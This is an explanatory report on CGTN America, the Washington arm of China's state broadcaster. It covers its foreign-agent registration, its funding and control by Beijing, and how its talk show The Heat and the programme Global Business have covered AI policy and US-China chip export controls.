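# CGTN America and The Heat: coverage of AI, chips and US-China technology rivalry

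## The channel, its programmes and the dispute over chips

CGTN America is the Washington production centre of China Global Television Network (CGTN), the international service of Chinese state television. It makes English-language news and talk programmes, which CGTN shows in more than 100 countries, including the United States. Two of these programmes, the talk show The Heat and the business programme Global Business, have covered artificial intelligence and US-China technology rivalry. In February 2019 the channel registered with the US Justice Department as a foreign agent, "out of an abundance of caution", as Laura Zhou reported in the South China Morning Post.

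### Ownership and money

China Central Television (CCTV), the state broadcaster, began running an English-language channel in 2000 and opened a Washington service, CCTV America, on 6 February 2012. On 31 December 2016 it moved its foreign-language channels to a new brand, CGTN, and CCTV America became CGTN America. Development Asia's short profile, *China Global Television Network (CGTN)*, gives the same launch date and lists production centres in Nairobi, Washington and London, with headquarters in Beijing.

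The company behind CGTN America is MediaLinks TV, LLC, at 1099 New York Avenue in Washington. It is a registered foreign agent and must report to the Justice Department every six months. Its *Supplemental Statement* (2026), which covers September 2025 to February 2026, describes the company as CCTV's Washington news bureau and names CCTV as its only foreign principal, meaning the foreign party it works for. CGTN is a division of CCTV, which has belonged since 2018 to China Media Group. Beijing formed the group by combining CCTV with China National Radio and China Radio International, and it works under the Publicity Department of the Chinese Communist Party.

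CCTV also funds the channel. For the half-year, MediaLinks TV reported a single receipt, $26.1 million from CCTV on 18 November 2025. It spent $31.3 million, including $24.4 million on staff and a little over $900,000 on bought-in content. Transmission cost less than $84,000, which is very little for a television channel, because of the route the programmes take.

### How the programmes reach American viewers

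MediaLinks TV transmits the programmes it makes in Washington to CCTV in Beijing, which re-transmits them on CGTN's international channel. Television broadcasters and cable companies around the world pick up that channel, including those that serve American viewers.

The Washington schedule runs daily from 2 to 9 p.m. Eastern Standard Time. For the other seventeen hours, the channel carries the same international feed as elsewhere. The hours may have changed, since MediaLinks TV says in its 2026 statement only that its programmes air under the CGTN America name in "a designated time slot". Its regular programmes in that period were World Today, Global Business, The Heat, China 24, Full Frame and Americas Now. It also made two specials, UN Insider and 2025 In Review.

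Besides cable, Americans can watch the channel on two websites that MediaLinks TV runs and through Sling TV, an internet television subscription service. MediaLinks TV also publishes a free app. On the App Store page *CGTN Now* in 2024, the company promised world news with an emphasis on the Americas and said it had twelve reporting staff in Central and South America, which it claimed no other English-language network could match. CGTN America has accounts on YouTube, Facebook, X, Instagram, TikTok, LinkedIn and Threads. MediaLinks TV also discloses accounts whose names don't indicate a link to the network, such as Newstoks and Pandaorama.

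Some of its offline promotion has a technology theme. On 24 October 2025 the company hosted an event in Washington on technological innovation, sustainable development and global governance. Four days later it distributed a promotional video at the TechCrunch conference in San Francisco, a gathering for start-ups and their investors. In February 2026 it also ran trailers for CCTV's Spring Festival gala in cinemas in seven American cities.

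An item with the CGTN logo may come from Beijing, London, Nairobi or Washington, so the logo alone does not identify CGTN America's output. Some programmes combine all four. CGTN describes The Link in its programme list as an hour-long bulletin with an anchor in each city. Podcasts and videos from the Washington operation often carry a notice that MediaLinks TV distributes them on behalf of CCTV. This notice is a good first test of origin, but it identifies only the distributor, and another newsroom may have made the item.

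A fuller record exists on disc, because the Foreign Agents Registration Act of 1938 (FARA) requires MediaLinks TV to send copies of its programmes to the Justice Department, which it does every month. The U.S. Department of Justice's *FARA Informational Materials* (2026), a one-page notice, records a disc that the company filed on 7 August 2026 but lists no programme titles. The public can view the current year's discs at the department's registration office in Washington, and must contact the office about earlier years. Someone outside Washington therefore has to reconstruct the schedule from podcasts, reposted videos, press releases and guests' web pages.

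### The Heat

*The Heat* is a current-affairs talk show on CGTN America that covers one news story per episode. StarTimes, a Chinese pay-television company with subscribers across Africa, listed it in a 2024 schedule as a daily show anchored from Washington, with a half-hour slot. Two podcast episodes from 30 and 31 May 2026, one on the US indictment of Raúl Castro and one on race relations in the United States, are still close to that length, at 27 minutes each.

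A full edition is usually a panel. In November 2022, the host discussed the 29th Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation summit with four guests, all listed in Boston University's *Heine Interviewed on APEC Summit and Evolving Global Economy*. An edition of CGTN America's *The Heat* (2026) on climate change and El Niño, which the news site Modern Ghana posted on 9 June, had three guests.

The podcast of CGTN America's *The Heat* also offers shorter interviews with a single guest. In mid-March 2026 its feed held five, all published within ten days and 8 to 18 minutes long. Two were about the war in Iran, and three were about the Two Sessions, the annual March meetings of China's legislature and its main political advisory body. One of the Two Sessions interviews was a nine-minute conversation about "AI Plus", Beijing's plan to bring AI into industries from manufacturing to everyday services.

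It is unclear how often the show now airs. StarTimes called it daily in 2024, but the show's podcast published only five items between 13 and 31 May 2026, two of them on the same day. Either the show has become less frequent or, more probably, the podcast carries only a selection. Either way, the podcast is a poor basis for counting how often The Heat has covered any subject, including chips.

The presenter most closely associated with the show is Anand Naidoo, a South African who began as a journalist at the Rand Daily Mail, a Johannesburg newspaper. According to iono.fm's *Interview with Anand Naidoo*, he was the South African Broadcasting Corporation's main evening news anchor in the mid-1990s, spent ten years at CNN in Atlanta from 1997, and joined Al Jazeera in 2007, where he hosted the discussion programme Inside Story. He joined the Washington channel in 2012, its first year, and became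 the anchor of The Heat.

### Global Business

Global Business is a business and market news programme that CGTN makes in several places under one title. The World Economic Forum's *Michael Wang*, a biography of one of its anchors, calls it CGTN's flagship business news programme and mentions market analysis from around the world. CGTN's *Global Business Europe* names Robyn Dwyer, formerly of the BBC and Sky News, as one of the London centre's presenters. TV Guide lists an edition about African business, anchored by Ramah Nyang in Nairobi.

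Washington produces the edition of Global Business that airs in the CGTN America block. This edition covers more than American business. In a press release datelined Washington, 12 March 2025, CGTN America (2025) announced a Global Business special on that year's Two Sessions, with a focus on China's economic policies and its work on AI. An episode's subject therefore does not show where CGTN made it. A clip titled only Global Business could come from any of the editions, so it counts as evidence about CGTN America only if something else ties it to Washington, such as a dateline, the MediaLinks TV notice or a known presenter.

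### Are the programmes still on air?

MediaLinks TV lists The Heat and Global Business among its regular programmes for the six months to 28 February 2026, so both were on air that winter. The latest evidence for The Heat is its climate edition of 9 June 2026. The disc of 7 August shows that the Washington operation was still producing material that summer, but not which programmes were on the disc. Both programmes were probably still running as of early December 2026, though the evidence is better for The Heat.

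Naidoo's position is less certain. A 2024 copy of his biography at iono.fm describes him as the current anchor of The Heat. The show's podcast descriptions from March and May 2026 and the June repost name the guests but not the host. He may well still present the show, but the last firm evidence that he did is from 2024.

### The dispute over chips

Training a large AI model takes an enormous number of simple calculations, which developers spread over thousands of specialised chips working in parallel. Performance depends on both the speed of each chip and how fast it exchanges data with memory and other chips. The American company Nvidia designs most of the leading chips, and their manufacture depends on American, Dutch and Japanese machinery. This gives Washington a way to slow China's progress in AI, and it justifies doing so by pointing to the technology's military uses.

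On 7 October 2022 the US Commerce Department began requiring licences to export the most powerful AI chips, and the equipment to make them, to China. It would generally refuse these licences. Nvidia responded with versions of its chips that exchanged data slowly enough to stay within the limits. In October 2023 the department restricted those versions too, and Nvidia designed a weaker chip, the H20. In December 2024 the department restricted exports of high-bandwidth memory, a component of AI chips, and added 140 organisations to its Entity List, which means that exports to them need a licence.

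The Trump administration changed its chip export policy several times in 2025. It blocked sales of Nvidia's H20 chip in April, agreed in July to license them, and in August arranged to take 15% of the revenue. In December Trump said he would allow sales of the much more powerful H200 for a 25% cut. A Commerce Department rule of January 2026 opened the H200 to case-by-case approval, while Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips remained barred. Trump and Xi Jinping met in Beijing in May and at the White House in September, as CSIS's *Trump-Xi 2026 Summits* (2026) records.

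China has imposed its own export controls. In 2023 it began requiring licences to export gallium and germanium, two metals used in chipmaking, and in December 2024 it banned their export to the United States. In October 2025 it announced broad controls on rare earths, then suspended them for a year after Trump and Xi met in South Korea.

On 16 October 2026 Beijing proposed tighter controls on AI exports in a draft list of 23 technologies, including some that involve models, agents and computing clusters. AsiaOne reported in *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (October 2026) that the draft covers deploying restricted models abroad but not access through websites or apps, and exempts technology already public through open-source releases or papers. Until a final list takes effect, exporters must register the listed technologies in advance, according to the newsletter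 ChinaTalk in *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (October 2026).

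## How Beijing directs the channel and why it registered as a foreign agent

CGTN America registered because the Justice Department concluded that the channel worked under the control of the Chinese state and sought to influence American opinion on the state's behalf. The department gave its reasons in a 17-page letter, *Obligation of CGTN America to Register under the Foreign Agents Registration Act* (20 December 2018). By then the channel had sent the department five letters and met its officials twice. Because the department was justifying a decision, it mainly collected evidence that supported that decision, but much of the evidence came from the channel's own documents.

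### The legal test

FARA is a disclosure law. It obliges agents of foreign interests to tell the public whom they work for, and leaves them free to publish what they like. An organisation must register if it acts for a foreign principal, at that principal's request or under its direction or control, and does certain kinds of work for it in the United States. The U.S. Department of Justice found that CGTN America did three kinds, any one of which would have been enough:

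- Political activities, which means trying to influence American officials or the public on US policy, or on the interests, policies or relations of a foreign government or party.
- Work as a publicity agent, which includes publishing or broadcasting material of almost any sort.
- Work as an information-service employee, which means supplying information about conditions in a foreign country.

The second and third definitions are so broad that nearly any foreign broadcaster with a Washington studio would meet them. Most of the letter therefore deals with political influence and control.

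The department named four foreign principals: the Chinese government, the Communist Party, China Media Group and CCTV. CGTN America has registered only as an agent of CCTV, so the notice on its videos names CCTV but not the Communist Party, which supervises the broadcaster.

### Why journalism was no defence

CGTN America argued that it did only genuine news reporting. FARA exempts news organisations only if US citizens own at least 80 percent of them, and the Chinese state owns CGTN America. The U.S. Department of Justice therefore did not have to decide whether the channel's work was real journalism.

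Accuracy and balance were also irrelevant, because the department asked whether the channel intended to influence Americans on subjects such as US policy or foreign relations. It wrote that reporting designed to change how Americans see a foreign government counts as political activity even if it is balanced. The department did not need to find that any CGTN America story was false, and true stories could still have been part of the case.

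Critics say that Washington applies the law selectively. The radio programme CounterSpin (2022) pointed out that the BBC, Canada's CBC and Germany's Deutsche Welle do not register, and argued that the foreign-agent label goes to outlets whose governments have poor relations with the United States. The ownership rule does not explain the difference, since Americans do not own those broadcasters either. Only the degree and purpose of state control over CGTN America could justify treating it differently.

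### The means of control

The most direct evidence is a January 2017 style guide for the Washington newsroom, which CGTN America itself gave to the U.S. Department of Justice. The guide says reporters need not write only from China's point of view, but adds, "We do expect you to include China's point-of-view." The stated reason is that Western stories may omit China's policy positions or report them unfairly. The guide also recommends primary sources on China, and the department noted that all of them were Chinese government bodies.

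The rules on sovereignty are much stricter. Staff may not call Taiwan's leader "president", must refer to "Taiwan authorities" rather than government officials, and may never show Taiwan's flag, which they crop out of pictures. After noting the rival names for disputed islands in the East and South China Seas, they must use only the Chinese ones. The department cited no comparable rule on trade, technology or export controls. Stories about chips fall under the general instruction to include China's view.

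The channel's leaders also came from CCTV. Ma Jing, the director general in 2018, reported to CCTV on the channel's overall performance. Ma and the two editors next in rank had each worked for CCTV for decades. The U.S. Department of Justice inferred that they had absorbed the habits of party-controlled media and that Beijing therefore had little need to censor them directly. This inference is plausible, but it is based on their careers, and the department did not cite a story that any of them had blocked.

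Its account of self-censorship relied on two scholars. Anne-Marie Brady, who studies Chinese propaganda, had written that state media encourage senior editors to join the party, which makes them subject to party discipline as well as the state's. Because they take the blame for political mistakes, they become very cautious. John Jirik, who worked for several years at CCTV News, the channel that became CGTN, said staff there could broadcast whatever managers had not expressly forbidden, but were not to question China's foreign policy or report news about the leadership before Xinhua, the state news agency, did. His account concerns the parent channel, not the Washington bureau. If the rule against questioning foreign policy also applied in Washington, it would cover China's response to export controls.

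CGTN America also sends its programmes from Washington to Beijing for transmission, which gives Beijing what Jirik called "final control" over the signal. The channel told the U.S. Department of Justice that Beijing broadcasts the programmes immediately, which would leave time to cut a feed but little time to edit one. The department gave no example of Beijing blocking a Washington programme, and CGTN America could also stream live to Americans on social media. Cable companies had no such control over the content, because their contracts required them to carry the channel unaltered, day and night.

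The department turned two of the channel's own arguments against it. CGTN America submitted a letter in which China Media Group promised that the 2018 merger would not change the channel's management or its independent reporting. The department replied that only a body with power over the channel could make that promise. CGTN America also argued that it could not be CCTV's agent because it was legally part of CCTV, and the department answered that this amounted to admitting that CCTV controlled it completely. Both replies are persuasive evidence that Beijing has the power to direct the channel, but they show much less about how often it uses that power.

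### The examples from the screen

The U.S. Department of Justice cited several examples of content that it believed served Chinese policy, including two from the Washington operation. After an international tribunal ruled against China over the South China Sea, CGTN America called the ruling a "so-called award" and presented the American position as hypocritical. The channel had earlier cut remarks about Tibet, press freedom and elections from an interview, according to a 2012 PBS report. The department also cited a flattering programme about Xi Jinping, broadcast by CGTN in October 2017, that did not mention human rights abuses or the suppression of dissent.

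The trade-war example was a short animated video in English with a caricature of President Trump. Its message was that his trade measures would hurt soybean farmers in the Midwest and might lose him and other Republicans votes. CGTN produced the video, and China Plus News, another Chinese state outlet, posted it on Twitter. The department did not say that CGTN America had any part in it. The video is good evidence of how the network argued about a trade dispute with Washington, but weak evidence about The Heat or the American edition of Global Business.

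The department also quoted Foreign Policy magazine, which had found that CGTN America's coverage of US domestic issues was "professional and not clearly slanted in one direction or another" but that its reports about China strictly followed party guidelines. Chip controls don't fit neatly into either category, because they are American policy directed at China.

The Washington Examiner later disputed the favourable half. Its article *CCP propaganda outlet pushes Democratic messaging on social media, hires liberal staffers* described dozens of CGTN clips, all from one August, that echoed Democratic talking points. The conservative outlet reviewed social media posts, so its findings do not apply to full-length panel discussions.

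### Registration under protest

CGTN America registered on 1 February 2019, the day after high-level US-China trade talks ended in Washington. In its filing, it denied that it engaged in political activities as FARA defines them, according to the South China Morning Post's *Chinese state-owned broadcaster registers with US as foreign agent under anti-propaganda law*. It also claimed editorial independence from the state and, according to BloombergQuint's *Chinese Network's Washington Bureau Registers as Foreign Agent*, pointed to its journalism awards.

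Ma made the same case in a memo to staff, which BuzzFeed News' *A Leaked Memo Says Chinese State TV Registered As A Foreign Agent* quoted. Ma wrote that the law did not require the channel to register and that registering did not make any of its reporters agents.

The style guide requires the newsroom to include the Chinese government's point of view and to use its vocabulary for Taiwan. These requirements are a form of state direction, which is hard to reconcile with the claim of complete independence. But the guide also allows other views, and it does not show that Beijing dictates individual stories.

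Insiders' accounts to reporters fit this middle position. Jim Laurie, a consultant to CCTV America, told PBS in 2012 that the Chinese wanted their perspective heard and thought traditional networks neglected parts of the world. Philip Cunningham, who had appeared on CCTV talk shows more than 100 times, went further. Speaking of CCTV generally, he described "political commissars" who helped shape the daily news and choose its topics. In 2019 the Washington journalists who spoke to BuzzFeed News complained mainly that management had registered as a foreign agent without warning them and then described the step as voluntary. One source at the network said it had already been hard to explain who they worked for.

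Press reports said that Beijing recalled Ma after the channel registered. The recall is weak evidence that Beijing wanted to punish Ma for the decision, because Ma was still signing the channel's filings on 6 November 2019, nine months after the registration.

Later in 2019, the association that runs the broadcasters' press gallery in Congress refused to renew the credentials of CGTN's journalists because its rules exclude registered foreign agents. The South China Morning Post's *Journalists with Chinese state broadcaster CGTN in US denied passes* quoted an association official who gave the registration as the reason.

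Registration establishes that CGTN America works for CCTV and distributes programmes carrying the notice on CCTV's behalf. It does not establish that a programme is inaccurate, that anyone in Beijing approved the script, or that a guest agrees with the Chinese government. The U.S. Department of Justice told the channel that it could continue to produce any content it chose after registering. Finding out whether a particular edition of The Heat followed the official line requires comparing what people said on it with what Chinese ministries were saying at the time.

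### Designation as a foreign mission

A year later, on 18 February 2020, the State Department used a different law to designate CGTN and four other Chinese state media organisations as foreign missions, a status that usually applies to embassies and consulates, as CPJ's *U.S. reclassifies 5 Chinese state media organizations as ‘foreign missions’* (2020) explained. An unnamed official told reporters that all five "take their orders directly from the top", according to DW's *US to tighten rules on Chinese state media*.

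CCTV and three more outlets followed in June. In the announcement, *Designation of Additional Chinese Media Entities as Foreign Missions*, State Department spokesperson Ortagus (2020) said the test was whether a foreign government substantially owned or effectively controlled an organisation. She said the decision was not based on anything the outlets had published and did not limit what they could publish, though she still called them propaganda outlets. The designation is a second official finding about control, but it adds no evidence about programme content.

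On 2 March 2020 the secretary of state, Mike Pompeo, limited how many people the designated outlets could employ in the United States (*Institution of a Personnel Cap on Designated PRC Media Entities*, 2020). He presented the cap as a response to China's harassment and intimidation of foreign journalists.

### The filings since 2024

MediaLinks TV, the company behind CGTN America, files under registration number 6633. The registrant was still called CGTN America in November 2019, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Exhibit B to Registration Statement* (2019). In that exhibit, the channel said its arrangement with CCTV was not based on a written contract or an exchange of letters.

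Three of the company's half-yearly statements give a picture of its finances:

| Period | Received from CCTV | Total spending | Spending on staff |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 2023 to February 2024 | $35.0 million | $28.0 million | $21.9 million |
| March to August 2025 | $21.5 million | $28.6 million | $21.9 million |
| September 2025 to February 2026 | $26.1 million | $31.3 million | $24.4 million |

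Staff account for more than three quarters of spending in each period. In the year to February 2026, MediaLinks TV spent $59.9 million, about $12 million more than CCTV paid it. The company declared no other income for its work on CCTV's behalf, so it probably drew on money it already held. In the statement for the winter of 2023–24, however, CCTV paid $7 million more than the company spent. A single half-year's receipts are therefore a poor guide to the channel's budget. CounterSpin cited a Voice of America report that CGTN spent more than $50 million on its American operations in 2020.

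In February 2019 the channel denied that it engaged in political activities. That November it said that it did, but attributed the conclusion to the Justice Department's FARA unit. In all three recent statements MediaLinks TV simply ticks "yes" and refers to its general description of its work. There it still compares itself to other foreign news bureaus in Washington and says that it offers news from a perspective that is "not Western-centric".

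Most of the promotional work the company declares is cultural. In February 2024 it gave out stuffed dragons at a hockey game on Long Island to mark the Chinese New Year. Some of the work is closer to economics and technology. In the six months to August 2025, MediaLinks TV held a panel in Chicago on opportunities in China, produced a special programme called Trade Balance, and hosted an event in Hollywood that invited people to submit visual works made with AI.

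The channel's leadership still appears to come from Beijing. MediaLinks TV's *Short Form Registration Statement* (2025) shows that Yan Liu, a Chinese citizen with a home address in Beijing, became president on 29 September 2025 and registered individually three weeks later. In its next half-yearly statement, the company listed her appointment in an appendix but answered "no" when asked whether anyone had become an officer in that period. The company fills in these forms itself, and they can contain mistakes.

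The monthly recordings could settle most questions about content, but the U.S. Department of Justice notices of July 2024, June 2025 and June 2026 contain as little detail as the one of August 2026. Written material is easier to check, and the company says it labels every item. The filed copy of a press release, CGTN America's *Lantern Festival Gala Spreads Festive Cheer Worldwide* (2026), is publicly available online and includes both the text and the notice naming CCTV.

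## How the programmes presented AI policy and chip controls

The known podcast listings of The Heat include one edition about the US dispute with Huawei and one about China's plan for AI. None of the listed titles or summaries is about chip controls, TikTok or DeepSeek, the Chinese company whose cheap AI model alarmed investors in American markets in January 2025. CGTN America published a summary of one to three sentences with each of the two technology editions, giving the subject, the guest and how the producers framed the conversation, but not the guest's answers.

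### How often technology came up

The Huawei edition dates from June 2019. The other listings come from four periods between 2019 and 2026:

| Period | Podcast items | Items on technology |
|---|---|---|
| November to December 2019 | 10 | None |
| July 2020 to May 2021 | 20 | One, on China's mission to Mars |
| 6 to 15 March 2026 | 5 | One on AI, and one that lists AI among its topics |
| 25 March to 13 May 2026 | 16 | None, judging by titles |

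The gap is most noticeable in August 2020, when President Trump moved to ban TikTok and the Commerce Department tightened its rules to cut Huawei off from chips made with American technology. CGTN America released four podcast items that month. Three were about the pandemic and its effects, and in the fourth the basketball player David West talked about racial justice protests, US-China ties and Hong Kong. The television show may still have covered both technology stories.

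Seven of the sixteen items that CGTN America released between late March and mid-May 2026 were about the war in Iran, and four more were interviews with finance officials at the Spring Meetings. The longest item, a 28-minute edition of 24 April called "China | Moving Forward", has no summary and may have covered technology.

The evidence for 2025 comes from the Institute for China-America Studies (ICAS), a Washington think tank that lists the media appearances of its senior fellow Sourabh Gupta. ICAS lists two appearances on The Heat in August 2025, to discuss tariffs along with India and the dismissal of the US government's chief labour statistician, and two more that November, one on tariffs and one on the G20 summit. The show therefore covered the trade dispute, at least on tariffs, in a year when chip policy changed repeatedly. Gupta has also spoken about US chip restrictions, but that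 interview was on a station in Busan, according to ICAS's *Senior Fellow Sourabh Gupta speaks on South Korean radio program Morning Wave*.

### The Huawei edition

The closest The Heat is known to have come to the chip dispute is *Why is the US targeting Huawei?*, a podcast from 3 June 2019. Less than three weeks earlier, the US Commerce Department had put Huawei, a Chinese maker of phones and network equipment, on its Entity List. CGTN America had registered as a foreign agent four months before the podcast.

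Signs of how a programme frames a dispute like this one include which questions are asked, who is blamed, whose losses are stressed, whether anyone states the American security argument, and whether anyone mentions Chinese subsidies, censorship or export controls.

The title is a question about Washington's motives, whereas "Is Huawei a security risk?" would have focused on the company. Still, one possible answer is that the United States had good reason to act, and an outlet hostile to Huawei could have used the same headline.

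The producers wrote that the United States was accusing Huawei of spying for the Chinese government, "increasing tensions ahead of a looming trade war". On this account, the accusation caused the tension, rather than anything Huawei might have done. The trade war was already well under way by then, as the two countries had been imposing tariffs on each other since July 2018.

The summary does not mention anyone's losses, and it wrongly introduces Huawei as the world's largest provider of smartphones. Samsung sold more. The mistake was more likely careless than deliberate. Huawei led the market in network equipment, which worried American officials most because the supplier of a telephone network may be able to intercept its traffic. Listeners who thought of Huawei mainly as a phone company would have found the spying accusation harder to understand.

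The American security argument appears plainly in the summary's first sentence, but only as an accusation. It is less clear who defended it. The only guest named is Nathan King, a senior correspondent for the network, not an American official or an outside critic of Huawei. The summary is cut off partway through its second sentence, and the remaining text does not mention Chinese subsidies, censorship or export controls.

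This is a mild form of the Chinese government's case. The coverage puts the burden of explanation on Washington but immediately reports what Washington alleges. The newsroom's style guide would have permitted this treatment.

### AI as an economic plan

The edition on AI policy is the "AI Plus" interview of 11 March 2026 with Chris Pereira, who runs a consulting firm in Shenzhen. CGTN America titled it "'AI Plus' initiative | China's next wave of growth", taking for granted that the plan would produce growth. The producers asked how Beijing would carry out the plan. More sceptical producers might have asked whether it would lead to growth or how it would affect jobs.

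The summary mentions no dispute, and therefore no blame or losses. Chip controls are still relevant, because a plan to put AI into every industry needs a lot of computing power. Pereira may have raised this in the interview, but the producers did not consider it important enough to mention in the description.

The interview was tagged as part of CGTN's Two Sessions coverage. So was another released that day, in which Robert Lawrence Kuhn, whom the show introduced as a China expert, gave his main conclusions from the meetings. The summary of Kuhn's interview covers the growth target and the next Five-Year Plan, and AI appears only in the tags. Five days earlier, the former US ambassador Chas Freeman had discussed the meetings and the future of US-China relations. Freeman's interview was the most likely of the three to cover export controls, but its summary mentions only investors, energy security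 and relations in general.

Global Business similarly covered AI alongside economic policy in its special on the 2025 Two Sessions. In both years, the Washington programmes covered Chinese AI when it came up in Beijing's political calendar, and they treated it as a matter of economic policy. American business channels also plan coverage around budgets and party conventions, so the timing alone is not evidence of instruction. But the programmes took their subject, and apparently much of their angle, from the Chinese government's own plan.

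### AI governance and safety

In October 2025 CGTN America interviewed Susan Ariel Aaronson, a research professor at George Washington University, about the global governance of AI. GW TAI (2025), the university's trustworthy-AI programme, reported that she discussed data governance and how it affects the spread of technologies such as AI. It named Mike Walter as the interviewer but did not name the show. Walter has presented interviews for The Heat, including one with Ukraine's ambassador in 2021, but that does not establish that this interview was for The Heat.

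CGTN's main international service had covered the same subject days earlier, with a more obvious national angle. Yang Zhao presented its half-hour discussion, *Embrace the AI era* (2025), and the guests included Liang Zheng of Tsinghua University in Beijing. CGTN introduced the programme by listing problems of ethics, regulation, security and responsibility, and then said that China's new Global Governance Initiative aimed to address them. GW TAI's two-sentence account of the Washington interview does not mention the initiative.

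CGTN returned to the theme in July 2026, after the World Artificial Intelligence Conference in Shanghai. It interviewed Jorge Heine, a former research professor at Boston University, about a new body for international cooperation on AI, founded with 29 countries. The university's account of the interview, *Jorge Heine Discusses AI Governance and Global Cooperation Post-World AI Conference*, does not identify which CGTN service conducted it.

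*Regulating AI*, an edition of CGTN Europe's London talk show The Agenda, began with a possible delay to parts of the European Union's AI Act. CGTN Europe told viewers that many people saw the delay as a victory for technology giants. The programme focused on a conflict between regulators and companies, and neither the United States nor China was central to it. Guests included Virginia Dignum, a professor of responsible AI who sits on a United Nations advisory body.

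Of the five programmes firmly linked to Washington, three treated AI as part of China's economy (the Pereira and Kuhn interviews and the Global Business special), one dealt with governance, and one, on Huawei, dealt with rivalry. None is known to have focused on AI safety, narrowly defined as preventing accidents, misuse or loss of control. Five programmes are too few to establish the channel's priorities, and the listings end before the most obvious occasion for a safety edition. In September 2026 Trump and Xi were expected to discuss AI at their meeting, and PBS News' *As China and U.S. compete for AI dominance, both have shared concerns* (2026) reported that both countries were worried about safety. The Heat was still active then, and CGTN America updated the show's podcast feed as late as 10 November.

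### Chip controls on CGTN's other services

CGTN's main service has covered chip controls repeatedly, and much more bluntly than the Washington podcast covered Huawei. Nothing in the descriptions of its programmes links them to CGTN America, so they are included here only for comparison.

Two short explainers from the summer of 2023 present US chip controls as harmful to the United States and ineffective against China. CGTN's *BizBeat Ep. 700* (2023), subtitled "U.S. chip war with China shoots itself in the foot", reports that American chip companies fear becoming casualties of a "self-defeating war". CGTN's *BizBeat Ep. 708* (2023) adds that the controls may not stop China's progress and that they make the country more resilient.

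A half-hour panel from the same year, CGTN's *U.S. chip war on China* (2023), asked how the restrictions were hurting American businesses, what each side would do next, and what recent talks between the two governments revealed. The wording of the first question presupposes this harm. CGTN listed no questions about the military uses of advanced chips.

The security argument does appear in a 2024 interview with John Neuffer, head of the Semiconductor Industry Association, the trade group of American chipmakers, but it is presented as already refuted. CGTN (2024) introduced him by stating, in its own voice, that the United States had "overstretched the concept of national security" to contain China. Neuffer may have disagreed on air, but viewers heard the network's judgment first.

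When Washington restricted high-bandwidth memory in December 2024, China's Commerce Ministry accused it of overstretching national security and abusing export controls. The ministry said the measures threatened global supply chains and harmed the chip industry everywhere, including American companies. CGTN's main service had already made the points about national security and harm to the chip industry, one of them in almost the same words. The summary of the Huawei podcast uses none of the ministry's vocabulary, and it reports the American accusation without calling it a pretext.

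The main service was gentler about DeepSeek. In CGTN's *Is DeepSeek America's 'Sputnik Moment'?* (2025), Angela Li, who chairs the China Development Forum at the London School of Economics, said supply chains were too interdependent for the Cold War comparison to work and urged the United States to stop treating the contest as zero-sum. CGTN's title still presented American "anxiety" and the danger behind it as the problem.

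CGTN Europe in London again took a different approach. *Chip Wars* began with a forecast that the semiconductor industry would be worth more than $1 trillion by 2030, then asked who was leading, where chips fitted into global trade tensions, and whether competition for skilled workers would come next. These questions do not blame either government. Because two CGTN services framed the same dispute so differently, neither reliably indicates how The Heat would have covered it.

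### Propaganda or ordinary criticism?

Many of the network's points about chips are also common in the United States. When the Biden administration issued its last major chip rule in January 2025, Nvidia wrote that it "would do nothing to enhance US security" and would weaken American competitiveness (Fortune, 2025). Four months later, Nvidia chief executive Jensen Huang called the controls "a failure". *Jensen Huang blasts U.S. curbs on the sale of Nvidia chips* (Dyos, 2025) reports that the company had just taken a $5.5 billion write-down after Washington began requiring licences for its sales to China.

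Nvidia had money at stake, but analysts who do not sell chips have made related arguments. On a podcast of the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, Adam Segal said that export controls were "catalyzing changes in the Chinese system" that would make it more innovative. He also rejected the Sputnik comparison, saying that AI, unlike the race to the moon, has no finishing line. BizBeat and Li made similar claims. A guest who makes such claims on a Chinese channel may believe them, and including them does not by itself make a programme propaganda.

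The stronger evidence of slant is what the main service left out of its descriptions. In written testimony for a congressional hearing, McGuire (2025) argued that restrictions on chipmaking equipment had slowed China's progress and that Washington should close the remaining gaps. He and Huang agreed that the policy had problems but drew opposite conclusions. CGTN's descriptions of its chip programmes include criticism like Huang's but none like McGuire's.

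They also omit China's own policies. BizBeat credited American pressure with making China more resilient, but Beijing had been pursuing self-sufficiency for years before the 2022 controls. According to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Export Controls and China* (2025), China adopted an industrial policy in 2014 that aimed to build a world-leading chip industry in every part of the supply chain by 2030. China's licensing rules for gallium and germanium took effect on 1 August 2023, within days of both BizBeat videos, but CGTN did not mention the rules in either description.

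## Who was invited to speak

Public sources name eight people who discussed AI, chips or technology rivalry on CGTN America's programmes. The names come from the channel's podcast, a CGTN article, the guests' institutions and a forum post. None of the eight is known to have argued for American export controls on the channel.

| Guest | Post at the time | Date | Programme | Subject |
|---|---|---|---|---|
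| Nathan King | Senior correspondent, CGTN | 3 June 2019 | The Heat | The US case against Huawei |
| Einar Tangen | Commentator with CGTN America | 4 July 2019 | The Heat | Huawei |
| Bey | Not established | 4 July 2019 | The Heat | Huawei |
| Chris Pereira | Head of a consulting firm in Shenzhen | 11 March 2026 | The Heat | The "AI Plus" plan |
| Robert Lawrence Kuhn | Introduced as a China expert | 11 March 2026 | The Heat | The Two Sessions, with AI among the tags |
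| Sourabh Gupta | Senior fellow, Institute for China-America Studies (ICAS) | 24 May 2023 | Global Business | The CHIPS Act and competition in semiconductors |
| Sourabh Gupta | As above | 11 December 2024 | Global Business | The appeal court ruling on TikTok |
| Sourabh Gupta | As above | 13 January 2025 | Global Business | The Supreme Court hearing on TikTok |
| Sourabh Gupta | As above | 20 January 2025 | World Today | TikTok's temporary return |
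| Susan Ariel Aaronson | Research professor, George Washington University | 6 October 2025 | Not named | Global governance of AI |
| Nina Xiang | Founder, China Money Network | Undated | World Today | The future of AI |

The dates are when CGTN or the guest's institution published the item, so some broadcasts may have been a few days earlier. The source for Xiang's interview with the presenter Elaine Reyes is a post by Kathleen Martin on a forum of the technology trade body CompTIA. The interview, on World Today, probably came from Washington, where the programme is made.

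Two of the eight, King and Tangen, had ties to the network. Pereira and Xiang came from business, Aaronson from a university and Gupta from a think tank. No former official appears in the table, although The Heat has interviewed several about relations with China. CGTN America released two conversations with Gary Locke, a former US ambassador to China, in February and March 2021. The description of the second refers to issues "from trade to human rights", but neither description mentions technology.

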